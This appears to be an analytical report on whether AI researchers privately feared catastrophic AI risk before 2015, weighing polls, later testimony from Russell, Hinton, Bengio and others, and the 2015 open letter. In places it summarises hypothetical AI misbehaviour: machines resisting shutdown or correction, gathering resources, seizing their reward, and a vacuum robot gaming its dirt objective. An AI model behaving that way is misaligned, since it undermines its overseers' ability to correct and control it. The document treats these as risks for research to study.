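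The blogger Alexander Kruel asked researchers about harm much more bluntly. He interviewed 37 experts, by AI Impacts' count, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012, and posted their answers online. His first question copied Sandberg and Bostrom's wording about dates almost exactly. He then asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", by which he meant a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe.

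Three researchers whose answers he posted together weren't worried. Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, put the probability at less than 1 percent. Tim Finin, a computer science professor at the University of Maryland, answered 0.001. Pat Hayes, who had written an influential paper on AI with John McCarthy in 1969, replied "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."

Hayes's answers seem sincere, and his reasons were much like the ones McCarthy had sent Michie in 1972. He saw no reason for a superintelligent machine to want power unless someone set out to build one that did, and he imagined it as an unworldly "boffin" that answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone. He also denied that machines improve themselves in any useful sense, arguing that a learning program becomes better informed but not more intelligent. Global warming troubled him more than any other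 risk.

Shane Legg, who had warned of disaster in his doctoral thesis, also answered Kruel. In another interview, quoted by Slate Star Codex, he said that the risks of advanced AI would start to matter in practice after machines passed the human level, which he expected in the mid-2020s. So researchers who answered under their own names disagreed about as widely as Michie's respondents had: some saw no risk, and others thought it serious.

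These three named sceptics all gave less than 1 percent, while the anonymous most-cited authors averaged 8 percent. The difference is consistent with hidden concern but doesn't establish it. Three people can't represent 37, and most of the 29 anonymous authors could have given answers just as low without changing their group's average. The questions also differed. Kruel asked only about extinction, and a catastrophe can be "extremely bad" without killing everyone. But he asked about badly made AI, which should have raised his respondents' answers.

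Kruel's respondents could also influence one another. Rohrer told Kruel he had been enjoying the earlier answers, so he knew what other researchers had said before he gave his own. None of these pollsters ran a proper test, which would ask the same people the same question twice, once with their names attached and once anonymously.

### Reluctance to answer in public

In both 1972 and 2013, some researchers told pollsters that the risk was more than trivial. Michie's poll suggests that they made up about half of those who answered, but the later averages don't show how many respondents held this view. Public warnings were rare, so few of these researchers can have said so publicly. They weren't necessarily hiding their opinions, since they may not have been asked before, and some may not have had an opinion until they saw the form. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to give a number for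 every outcome. Rohrer, who was free to explain his answers, called some of them "wild-ass guesses".

The best evidence about concealment comes from eleven replies that Kruel posted, without names, from experts who had declined to answer his questions or didn't want their answers published. Several said that they lacked expertise or that the questions had no simple answer. One said that he was a roboticist, not a futurist, and generally tried to avoid speculation.

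At least two of the researchers who wrote to Kruel were firm sceptics, though they were writing privately and had no audience to impress. One called speculation about AI a waste of time because no existing technique seemed likely to produce human-like intelligence. Another doubted that a human-level machine would be much more successful at making itself smarter than human researchers had been.

Three gave reasons related to publicity. One worked for a company whose policies didn't allow such interviews. Another wasn't comfortable answering "for a public audience". The third was unwilling to express a firm opinion publicly and added, "Of course in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming!"

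That last remark is the closest thing in these polls to an admission that a researcher's public and private views differed. But the same expert had just said that only well-informed people should give probabilities, and that he wasn't one of them. The remark doesn't show whether he would have told a friend at the bar that he was frightened or that the subject was nonsense.

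## What researchers later recalled

Most of the evidence that AI researchers were privately concerned comes from what a few of them said after the subject had become respectable. Some of them are among the most eminent in AI, and they had no obvious reason to lie. But it matters when each of them spoke and which years he was describing.

### Russell's remark about senior colleagues

Stuart Russell gave the testimony that comes closest to the claim. He said he was finding that senior people in the field who had "never publicly evinced any concern before" were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

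Scott Alexander quoted the remark on Slate Star Codex in May 2015. He introduced it as something Russell had written while acting as an ambassador to other academics, but gave no title or date for it. The opening words, "What I'm finding is", sound more like an interview. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) discussed Alexander's article on the Future of Life Institute's website on 24 May, so Russell must have made the remark by then.

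The earliest possible date is harder to determine. On 28 February 2014 Russell talked to the charity evaluator GiveWell about why his colleagues neglected the risk, and GiveWell's notes don't mention any who were privately worried. If people had already been confiding in him, he had an obvious reason to bring it up then. GiveWell may have left it out, but he more likely made the remark in the following fifteen months.

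The date matters because Russell was describing what his colleagues thought at the time he spoke. He placed only their public silence in the past and didn't indicate when their private concern had begun. His description would fit a professor who had been afraid since 1995 and told nobody, but also one who read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the autumn of 2014 and changed her mind a week before speaking to him.

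The remark is reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that in about 2014 or early 2015 some senior researchers had a concern they hadn't yet made public. Russell was in a good position to hear about it. He had co-written the standard textbook, so colleagues could raise the subject with him without feeling that they were dealing with a crank. But that also made his sample unusual, since people who were worried had a reason to seek him out. Others may have said his concern deserved serious thought just to be polite to a distinguished colleague. Russell gave no names or numbers, and ten confidants, less than 1 percent of a field of 1,200, would have been enough to justify his words.

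In 2026, Russell was still reporting other people's private worries, by then those of the heads of AI companies. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he said that nearly all the leading chief executives had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they would say, "I wish I could stop". Courthouse News reported his explanation that they carried on because, although each wanted to "disarm", investors would fire any who did so alone. He also pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction.

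Outsiders can partly check the 2026 account, because some of the executives had spoken publicly and Russell gave a reason why the others held back. His remark about senior researchers is harder to check, because he offered no public statement to compare it with and no reason for their silence.

### What Russell told GiveWell in 2014

GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is better evidence about the earlier period than later recollections are, because Russell had less hindsight. He spoke before *Superintelligence* came out and almost a year before the open letter. The notes are GiveWell's summary of his main points, and the wording may not be his.

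Russell offered several reasons why a large community of AI experts gave little attention to long-term risks. For years the idea had been confined to science fiction and to people on the fringe of the AI community, who usually lacked strong technical credentials. Experts were deeply invested in the benefits of AI and sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology. Most were also busy with near-term problems, and working on abstract dangers would have left less time for their current projects.

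He thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the question. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to start building one, and expected them to then need a few years to publish it and get some useful results. He doubted that DARPA (the US military's research agency) or the National Science Foundation would pay for such work before then.

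Russell was mostly explaining why his colleagues hadn't thought about the risk. Of his explanations, only the association with science fiction gives a worried researcher much reason to keep quiet, and even then, someone who heard the idea mainly from novelists and people without technical training could honestly have concluded that it was wrong. A researcher who saw warnings as technophobia probably didn't share the worry. One who had no time for the subject, no method for studying it and no prospect of a grant is unlikely to have formed a considered view.

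He also recalled running a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s. He came away with the impression that most people in the field weren't interested in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. He said earlier workshops on human-level AI had concentrated on whether it was feasible.

This is one man's impression after about fifteen years, and GiveWell didn't record who came or what they said. But Russell would have been a very sympathetic host to a researcher who was privately worried, since he had already asked in his textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. He was looking for interest and remembered finding little. Some of the guests may have been worried and hidden it from one another, but boredom is a simpler explanation for his impression.

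Russell told Quanta Magazine much the same about 1994, when the textbook first came out. He said that people in AI weren't thinking much about success, and added, "Probably it was just too far away." So he reported private concern among senior researchers in about 2014, but remembered researchers in the 1990s as not having thought much about the matter.

Russell also told GiveWell that the case for putting off the question was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, around 2009 or 2004, because progress in many parts of AI had accelerated. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which he advised, he wrote in December 2014 that senior AI researchers were considerably more optimistic about the field's prospects than they had been even a few years before, and that people should therefore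 be more concerned about the risks. He told Quanta Magazine that over the previous few years people had also refined their explanation of why a very capable machine might be dangerous. The most convincing version, he said, was that it would pursue a goal its designers had specified slightly wrongly.

This offers a simple explanation for the private concern he was hearing about. Some senior researchers began to worry after seeing progress speed up and hearing better arguments, and they told a colleague before they told the public. Some may have had older fears too, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

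According to the GiveWell notes, the 2009 AAAI panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. But the panel's chairs had written that radical outcomes were unlikely, and had given no dates. Within five years, either Russell or GiveWell had turned a statement about likelihood into one about timing, even though both were following the subject closely.

### A new kind of denial in 2016

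Russell (2019) suggested that some of his colleagues were publicly taking a position at odds with what the field had always assumed. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, he objected to a sentence in the 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the Stanford programme that Eric Horvitz had founded. The study panel had written that no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible".

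To Russell's knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure and had been fooling everyone. The panel gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected the real reason for it was "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack on AI.

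The public record supports Russell's view that this was new. Halevy, Brooks and the other researchers who dismissed the risk between 2001 and 2013 never flatly said that nobody could build human-level AI. But Russell made the panel's sentence sound stronger than it was. The panel wrote "probably", and it was comparing real AI with the robots in films. A researcher could doubt that anyone will ever build a race of robots and still accept that a computer program may one day outthink people.

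If Russell was right about the motive, the panel's members were doing something close to preference falsification. But they would have been hiding a belief that superhuman AI was possible, not that it was dangerous. They were also writing after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had made the danger front-page news. AI researchers had much less to defend themselves against in 2005, so anyone who remembers the field as hostile to the subject may be remembering 2015 or 2016.

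Russell also collected arguments against worrying about AI that he had read in articles or heard at conferences. Some researchers pointed out that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Others argued that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will, or that intelligence can't be infinite. Russell called these arguments "denial", which suggests that the speakers knew better, but they sound more like the first thing that came to mind. An expert who had been suppressing a serious fear for twenty years would probably have thought of a better argument.

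One of the better arguments Russell quoted came from Yann LeCun, who saw no reason why AI systems should have an instinct for self-preservation unless people built it in. Russell replied that a machine with almost any goal would avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving the goal. John McCarthy had made a point similar to LeCun's in a private 1972 letter to Donald Michie, who wanted to hear about dangers. Sceptics evidently found the argument convincing even when they weren't trying to reassure the public.

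### Horvitz's account

Horvitz was unusually well placed to learn what senior researchers privately thought, since he had assembled the AAAI panel and chaired its meeting. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the Stanford programme to that panel. He recalled that its members had "overall expressed optimism" about what AI would do for people and society, and that each of its groups had also identified concerns for further study. He didn't describe anyone as alarmed.

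Loss of control was one of 18 topics he proposed for the new programme. He wrote that "some have speculated" about it, and asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and how to make them less likely. Research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, he wrote, or help prevent them. In either case, "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." Under another topic, he asked whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop important research. He expected delays in putting useful AI to work, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced.

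Horvitz seems to have thought loss of control was unlikely but worth studying, as he had said in 2009 and 2011. He put it on the agenda of a programme meant to last a hundred years, which could be read as a sign of hidden concern. But it was one topic among many, and he also treated public fear as a problem in its own right.

He was blunter in a January 2015 video he made after winning an AAAI prize, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. He raised the concern that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, then said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems. The article also quotes an essay he had co-written, which described AI doomsday scenarios as more science fiction than science fact.

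Three months later he appeared on the American radio programme *Science Friday* with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. He complained that the press had over-interpreted a few words to present him and Bill Gates as holding opposite views. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, quotes him as saying that he and Gates agreed "there needs to be attention focused on these issues", and that he remained "largely optimistic" about the outcome.

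Readers of ITPro would have taken Horvitz for an opponent of the people who were worried, and readers of Galef's article on the institute's website would have taken him for an ally, but his opinion had hardly changed between the two. He thought people would probably keep control of AI, partly because they would work at it, so he wanted them to do that work.

Horvitz had reasons to sound reassuring. He ran a research laboratory for Microsoft and had openly worried that fear could hold back AI. But he gave the same view of the risk to a university, to readers of a trade website, and on the radio alongside two of the best-known advocates of concern. He is the clearest example among these witnesses of a sincere sceptic, if the term includes people who think a small risk deserves some research.

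### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did more than almost anyone to develop deep learning, and both became prominent in warning about AI in 2023. Both have said that they weren't worried before 2014, so their later warnings aren't evidence of hidden concern in that period.

Hinton discussed the matter in *Godfather of AI*, a June 2025 episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that some dangers had always been obvious, such as weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. But he had been "slow to recognize" that machines might one day become smarter than people and make them irrelevant. He said that others had seen this 20 years earlier, but that he had realised only "a few years ago" that the risk was real and might arrive quite soon.

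Hinton's last point combines two beliefs, that the risk is real and that it might be close. He could have accepted long before that machines would eventually overtake people, but given it no more thought because he expected it to take so long. His answer is consistent with sincere scepticism about timing, but also with never having considered the question properly.

The reasons he gave in 2023 were about recent technology. In comments to the *New York Times*, quoted by Fortune (2024), he suggested comparing current AI with AI five years earlier and projecting the difference forwards. He was also troubled that when one copy of a model learns something, all the other copies can receive that knowledge at once, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

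Hinton is also an example of how an employer can discourage candour. According to Fortune, he left Google in 2023 so that he could warn the public without corporate constraints. But he had worked there for only ten years and had spent most of his career as a university professor, so worries about Google can't explain why he gave no warning in 1995 or 2005.

Bengio had a similar explanation for coming to the subject late. He wrote *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) to understand why leading researchers disagreed so strongly about the largest risks. In it, he said that for most of his career he hadn't considered that his science could be put to harmful uses, because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities" and the work was purely academic. He called this "wrong and short-sighted". He also thought he hadn't paid enough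 attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

He changed his mind almost a decade after the period this report covers. He told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was "visceral", and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. He compared the experience to believing all your life that you had acted well and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

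In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had been interested in "the topic" for about a decade. This could suggest an earlier private worry, though being interested in a topic doesn't mean being worried about it. He may also have meant AI's effects on society in general, since he went on to discuss discrimination, bias and the concentration of power. He was certainly discussing superintelligence by early 2015, when he argued that people shouldn't be concerned about it.

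### A worried student in Montreal

The account of those arguments comes from David Krueger, who joined Bengio's research group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He writes in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because he was worried about human extinction.

Krueger already thought that advanced AI might replace people, but he expected it to be at least a century away. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course and learned that a neural network from Hinton's team had won the leading competition in image recognition. He writes that in one afternoon his estimate fell to a couple of decades. The result turned a remote concern into a pressing one for him, though he was then a musician choosing a graduate school, not an established researcher.

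He arrived in Montreal with three guesses about the experts there. They might have good reasons not to worry, they might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or they might not have thought about it. He found that most hadn't thought about it, although a few did welcome the idea of replacement.

As an example, Krueger describes a conversation over drinks in which a labmate asked the group what would happen once there was superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth" and that what came after was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They seemed surprised by his view, and even that he had one.

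Krueger's labmate brought up superhuman AI, so the subject wasn't forbidden. The anonymous expert had told Alexander Kruel that he might be more forthcoming in a bar, and this setting was similar, since Krueger's labmates were drinking and no reporter was present. Someone had just admitted to an extreme version of the fear, but Krueger doesn't recall anyone taking his side.

He describes no one but himself as hiding a worry. He was "laying low" at the start of his degree because he didn't know how people would react. A new student who is surprised to have been admitted has more to lose from seeming strange than a full professor does. If researchers were hiding concern before 2014, this may have been more common among junior researchers, whose views the press and pollsters usually didn't ask for.

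The larger argument came after *Superintelligence* was published. Krueger writes that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation in the press, and that they discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves. He remembers Bengio saying that people read too much science fiction. Bengio played down the risk on Canadian radio, then shared the broadcast on the group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger objected, and the discussion grew to 66 replies, 21 by him and 11 by Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

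Bengio was a busy professor, so the eleven emails he wrote defending his position suggest that he believed it. They also complicate his later statement that he hadn't paid enough attention. By 2015 he had heard the case for concern from his own student and rejected it at some length. He may not have paid enough attention before 2014, but in 2015 he was a sceptic who had considered the question, even if not very deeply.

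Krueger's evidence has limits. He knew one laboratory, and in 2013 deep learning was a fringe subject with only a handful of research groups. People who studied planning or robotics may have thought differently. He has also spent more than a decade as an advocate, and he writes that the arguments against concern were and are poor. Someone with that opinion will be inclined to conclude that his opponents hadn't thought about the issue. But his report that his labmates were surprised is harder to attribute to bias than his judgement of their arguments.

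### Sorting the testimony

| Witness | When he spoke | Whom he described | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, to GiveWell | February 2014 | AI researchers in the late 1990s | Unexamined question |
| Russell, to Quanta Magazine | 2015 | AI researchers in about 1994 | Unexamined question |
| Russell, on Slate Star Codex | By May 2015 | Senior colleagues at the time he spoke | Hidden concern, later change of mind, or both |
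| Horvitz | 2014 | The AAAI panel of 2009, and himself | Sincere scepticism |
| Selman | January 2015 | The same panel, and the field since then | Sincere scepticism, followed by later change of mind |
| Bengio | 2023 | Himself, for most of his career | Unexamined question |
| Hinton, in The Singju Post | 2025 | Himself, until a few years earlier | Unexamined question or sincere scepticism |
| Krueger | 2026 | His labmates from 2013 | Unexamined question |
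| Krueger | 2026 | Himself in 2013 | Hidden concern, for a short time |

David McAllester isn't in the table because he published his concern in 2009 and had nothing to recall later. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds too late to be examples of a change between 2012 and 2015, so the table classifies what they say about their earlier views.

Counting the rows would be misleading, because Russell and Krueger supply five of the nine and both wanted the field to take the risk more seriously. The researchers they remember as indifferent might have thought they were making a reasonable decision to work on something else. It is also hard to tell researchers who never examined the question from those who were sincerely sceptical, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has a good reason not to examine what it would do. Bengio said he did not think about the harm because human-level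 AI seemed far off, and Russell guessed that everyone had the same reason in 1994.

### Hindsight and self-interest

Each witness has some stake in the story. Russell has written a book about the problem and founded a research centre to work on it. His statement that researchers in the 1990s weren't thinking about success makes him look ahead of his time for writing about it. If senior colleagues privately agreed with him by 2015, as he said, the concern had more support than it seemed to, and others could feel safer voicing it. Both statements can be true and still help him. But in 2014 he would have had more to gain from telling GiveWell that many researchers privately agreed with him, and as far as the notes show, he told them that the field wasn't interested.

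Krueger's post reprints the email that started the argument of 2015, which allows a rare comparison between his memory and a document from the time. In 2026 he recalled that virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him or called him crazy. In the email, he wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He agreed more with the "alarmists" than with their critics, "although certainly not entirely", and ended by offering to discuss the subject with anyone. He may have sounded more positive than he felt because his supervisor would see the email. Ten more years of arguing may also have made him remember 2015 as bleaker than it felt at the time.

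Kuran observed that after a revolution people like to say they turned against the old regime early. Scientists who now warn about AI should be similarly tempted to remember a long-standing unease, but Hinton and Bengio do not claim one. Both admit that they were slow to become concerned, which makes their accounts more believable because it gives them less credit for foresight.

For people who built the technology, though, an early worry would be awkward to remember. A researcher who says he was afraid in 2005 has to explain why he carried on for another 18 years, which is harder than admitting he was slow to see the risk. Bengio's comparison with the bomb shows that he felt this difficulty keenly, and the difficulty gives both men a motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to forget any doubts they had. Bystanders who had merely stayed quiet would not have this problem. After 2023, when Hinton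 and Bengio had said far more alarming things in public, these bystanders could safely say "I was always a little worried" and even get credit for it.

It is therefore significant that no senior researcher among these witnesses says he hid such concern himself. Russell attributes private concern to unnamed colleagues, and Krueger was a student. Six witnesses are too few to prove that no senior researcher was hiding such concern. But a researcher who was frightened in 2005 would probably have written to somebody about it, and could publish the email now, as Krueger has.

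## The open letter of January 2015

Only a handful of witnesses recall earlier private concern, but thousands of people signed the open letter of January 2015 under their own names, including some of the best-known AI researchers in the world. The letter came soon after years of apparent indifference, and whether the signatures prove that researchers had been worried all along depends on what the signatories agreed to and why they signed when they did.

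### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce catastrophic risks from new technology, held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for it. Russell, Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind were on the organising committee.

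According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended and the Chatham House Rule applied, which the institute took to mean that nobody's statements would be made public without their permission. The LessWrong forum post *Slides online from The Future of AI* adds that the organisers didn't make the event public until it was over. The institute's website had an account of the conference by 11 January, when Galef (2015) briefly described it in *AI Conference*.

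These conditions encouraged candour, but they left outsiders with little more than a programme, a group photograph and the slides that speakers chose to post. On the afternoon of 4 January, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Selman presented his slides about the field's change of mind. If a senior researcher admitted to an old fear afterwards, the rule kept the admission private.

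The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, covers nearly 80 people. By a rough count, 25 did AI research. Eleven worked for MIRI or for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, whose work included studying risks from AI. The others included economists, lawyers, philosophers, physicists, investors and Google executives. Participants attended by invitation, so their views can't show how common concern was in the field. Neither Rodney Brooks nor Andrew Ng is in the booklet.

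Russell drafted the letter and, according to Quanta Magazine, was the first to sign it. It circulated at the conference, according to a participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. Russell also drafted a longer document on research priorities with Daniel Dewey, another of the Oxford researchers, and Max Tegmark. In a footnote to the version of 23 January 2015, they thank Horvitz, Selman and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, among others, for their comments. Those three had served on the 2009 AAAI panel, so members of that panel helped to shape what people were signing.

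### What the letter asked for

The four-paragraph letter, as printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), commits its signatories to very little. They agreed that AI research was progressing steadily, that its impact on society would probably grow, and that the benefits could be huge. They recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They called this research important and timely.

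The letter doesn't mention loss of control. The word "control" occurs once, in "control theory", a branch of engineering. "Risk", "danger", "superintelligence" and "human-level" don't occur, and the only word for anything bad that AI might do is "pitfalls". That word covers both losing control of machines more capable than people and a self-driving car misreading a road sign, so a researcher who worried only about cars could sign without reservation.

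Russell also presented the research as a continuation of work the field already approved of. He named the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as an earlier project with the same motives. That panel had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and loss of control, so its members could sign the letter without retracting that view.

The attached document is more explicit. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the version published in *AI Magazine*, began with short-term problems such as unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divided the technical work into four parts:

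- verification: proving that a system meets its specification
- validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't do something unwanted anyway
- security: stopping outsiders from manipulating it
- control: keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can score well by repeatedly emptying its dirt container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

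The long-term section of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" applied the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Such a machine might resist being switched off or given a different task, and might gather resources it was never meant to have, as Omohundro had argued. A very capable system trained by reward might try to seize control of the reward itself, as McCarthy had told Michie in 1972. The paper suggested designing machines that don't resist correction, and building containers to confine machines that might resist it.

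This passage describes control risk clearly. But Russell and his co-authors argued only that the research was worth a modest investment if there was a "non-negligible" probability that researchers would succeed in building such machines in the foreseeable future. They compared this investment to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their houses to burn down. They also quoted at length the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A reader could agree with the whole document and still think that catastrophe was very unlikely.

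Signatories hadn't necessarily read the research priorities document or agreed with all of it. In *AI Magazine*, Russell and colleagues described the signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here", but the letter mentions the document only as a source of examples.

### Who signed, and when

Most of the signatures came quickly. The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015), put out by its AI institute, reported more than 6,000. The newsletter mentions an announcement made in January 2015 and a student who was due to defend his thesis in March, so the letter reached that total within about three months. *AI Magazine*'s reprint of the letter (2015) gave nearly 7,000 "by press time" for an issue that the journal's website dates 31 December 2015. The Future of Life Institute's own page later reported over 8,000, next to a counter showing 11,251, but dates neither figure.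 (The page gives 28 October 2015 as the letter's publication date, which can't be right for a letter that people were reading in January.)

Many of the signatories did not work in AI. Anyone could sign online, and *AI Magazine* reported that the signatories included journalists, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. It also mentioned "many AAAI Fellows", without giving a number. The institute's page lists 86 prominent signatories, of whom 50 to 55 were AI researchers by a rough count. If the field had 1,200 members, 50 would be about 4 percent of it. If one in ten of the nearly 7,000 signatories did AI research, there would be about 700, which is more than half of the same field. This range is too wide to be much use, and the field was probably larger, which would make both shares smaller.

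The published list of signatories probably can't show who followed whom. *AI Magazine* states that it printed the earliest names in the order they signed, but the first 35 all belong to AI researchers or founders of AI companies, followed by technology entrepreneurs and investors, then professors of other subjects, then staff from MIRI and Oxford. People don't sign in that order unless someone arranges them. The actual order would have been useful because, if a few famous people signed first and many others followed, that would fit Kuran's model of how hidden opinions come into the open.

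At least five of the AAAI panel's 25 members signed: its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, along with Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth. Itamar Arel, who had criticised the panel's scepticism in print, also signed. David McAllester, who had dissented from the panel's reassuring advice, isn't among the printed names, although he may be further down the full list.

Several people who didn't share Russell's concern also signed, including Horvitz, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. According to David Krueger, though, Bengio sent his research group an article criticising the letter.

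The published lists of signatories include none of the seven people whose public dismissals between 2001 and 2013 are best documented (Halevy, Brooks, Hofstadter, Hawkins, Allen, Greaves and Dechter). Someone who had mocked the idea in 2008 and signed in 2015 would have been an interesting witness, but the lists don't include one.

### From signatures to hidden concern

To get from the letter to the conclusion that the field had been hiding its worry, one has to accept four premises:

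1. The AI researchers who signed were expressing concern about control risk.
2. They made up a substantial share of the field.
3. They had been concerned since before 2014, because so many people could not have become worried so quickly.
4. They had kept quiet because of what speaking up would cost them.

The signature counts do not establish the size of the share. Each of the other premises might explain why someone signed, but so might simpler reasons.

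The letter's wording is the main problem for the claim that signatories were expressing concern, because people can support research into AI's possible negative effects without believing that AI threatens humanity. Many respondents took this position in an informal email poll of students, staff and alumni by the University of Georgia's institute, which called the letter "rather modest". Of the roughly 70 people who replied, 11 were current or former faculty. Nine of the 11 said that AI would never pose a significant threat to human existence, and seven said that research into its possible negative effects was worth funding, so at least five held both opinions. At least a third of all respondents held both.

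The poll was small and unscientific, and it asked about negative effects on society in general, but the letter was roughly as broad. If those five had signed the letter, someone counting signatures would have recorded them as worried.

### What Dietterich and Horvitz thought they had signed

Dietterich and Horvitz, second and third on the list of signatories, published their views on 26 January 2015, about three weeks after the conference. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they observed that several "luminaries" had been speaking publicly about AI as a threat to humanity's future, and wrote that it was natural for new technologies to "generate new anxieties".

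They went on to say that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". A LessWrong post now called *(misleading title removed)* quoted this passage, and the poster concluded that the two men didn't really believe superintelligence was possible. Others objected that he had cut the quotation off mid-paragraph and that both men had just signed the open letter. One thought the two men were telling the public not to panic because researchers were already working on safety. Even people who followed the subject closely and had the essay to read couldn't agree on what two of the most prominent signatories believed.

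That October, Dietterich and Horvitz published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They dropped the line about science fiction and now wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating possible loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They wanted deeper study of whether superintelligence could cause even temporary losses of control. If that study found a significant risk, they wrote, researchers would have to develop safety practices to reduce it.

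They said it was more important for the field to concentrate on five more immediate risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, confusion when control passes between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits on learning and reasoning, although they accepted that a machine redesigning itself might make significant jumps in ability.

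Dietterich explained the objection in an essay of his own. As Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, put it, such an explosion "will not happen by accident". A system would have to go through four steps again and again:

- run experiments on the world, because it can't get far beyond human knowledge by thought alone
- discover shortcuts for problems whose cost otherwise grows exponentially with their size
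- design new computers and algorithms that use those shortcuts
- give its creations the autonomy and resources to do the same.

Dietterich thought the first and third steps feasible and said that few computer scientists would claim all the shortcuts had been found. He thought only the last step dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. He believed engineers could easily limit a new system's resources, as they do every day in testing. His argument is weak here because a very capable system might persuade someone to lift the limits, an objection he mentioned but left to science fiction. But he also wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion", and that people must not give autonomy to systems they can't control.

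He and Horvitz had therefore endorsed research on a risk they thought was small. The 2009 AAAI panel, to which both belonged, had recommended something similar. Comparing their January and October articles suggests that they became somewhat more willing to discuss loss of control during 2015, perhaps because critics had complained about the earlier version. If they had been suppressing a serious fear for years, they now had a good opportunity to express it. They were the AAAI's president and a former president, with a sympathetic audience, famous allies and a magazine read throughout their profession, yet they ranked the risk below software bugs.

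Some signatories, however, had been concerned before 2014 and had said so publicly. Shane Legg and Steve Omohundro had published clear warnings in 2008, and Andrew Davison had described milder worries on his website.

### Progress and publicity

So many people could have become worried this quickly, because much had happened in AI in the previous three years. The letter cites "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification and other tasks, and gives progress as the reason the research was timely. Selman offered the same explanation in Puerto Rico. A researcher who in 2010 sincerely expected human-level AI to be a century away could have revised that estimate by 2015, and signing the letter took only a few minutes.

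But better machines didn't alarm everyone who signed. Dietterich and Horvitz called progress in AI "slow, yet steady" and saw "surprisingly little" progress towards general intelligence. According to the University of Georgia's newsletter, there had been no grand theoretical breakthrough in 2014, and people had started to notice AI only because it was now in their phones and Google and Facebook were buying AI companies. So some signatories, but not all, probably signed because deep learning had changed their minds.

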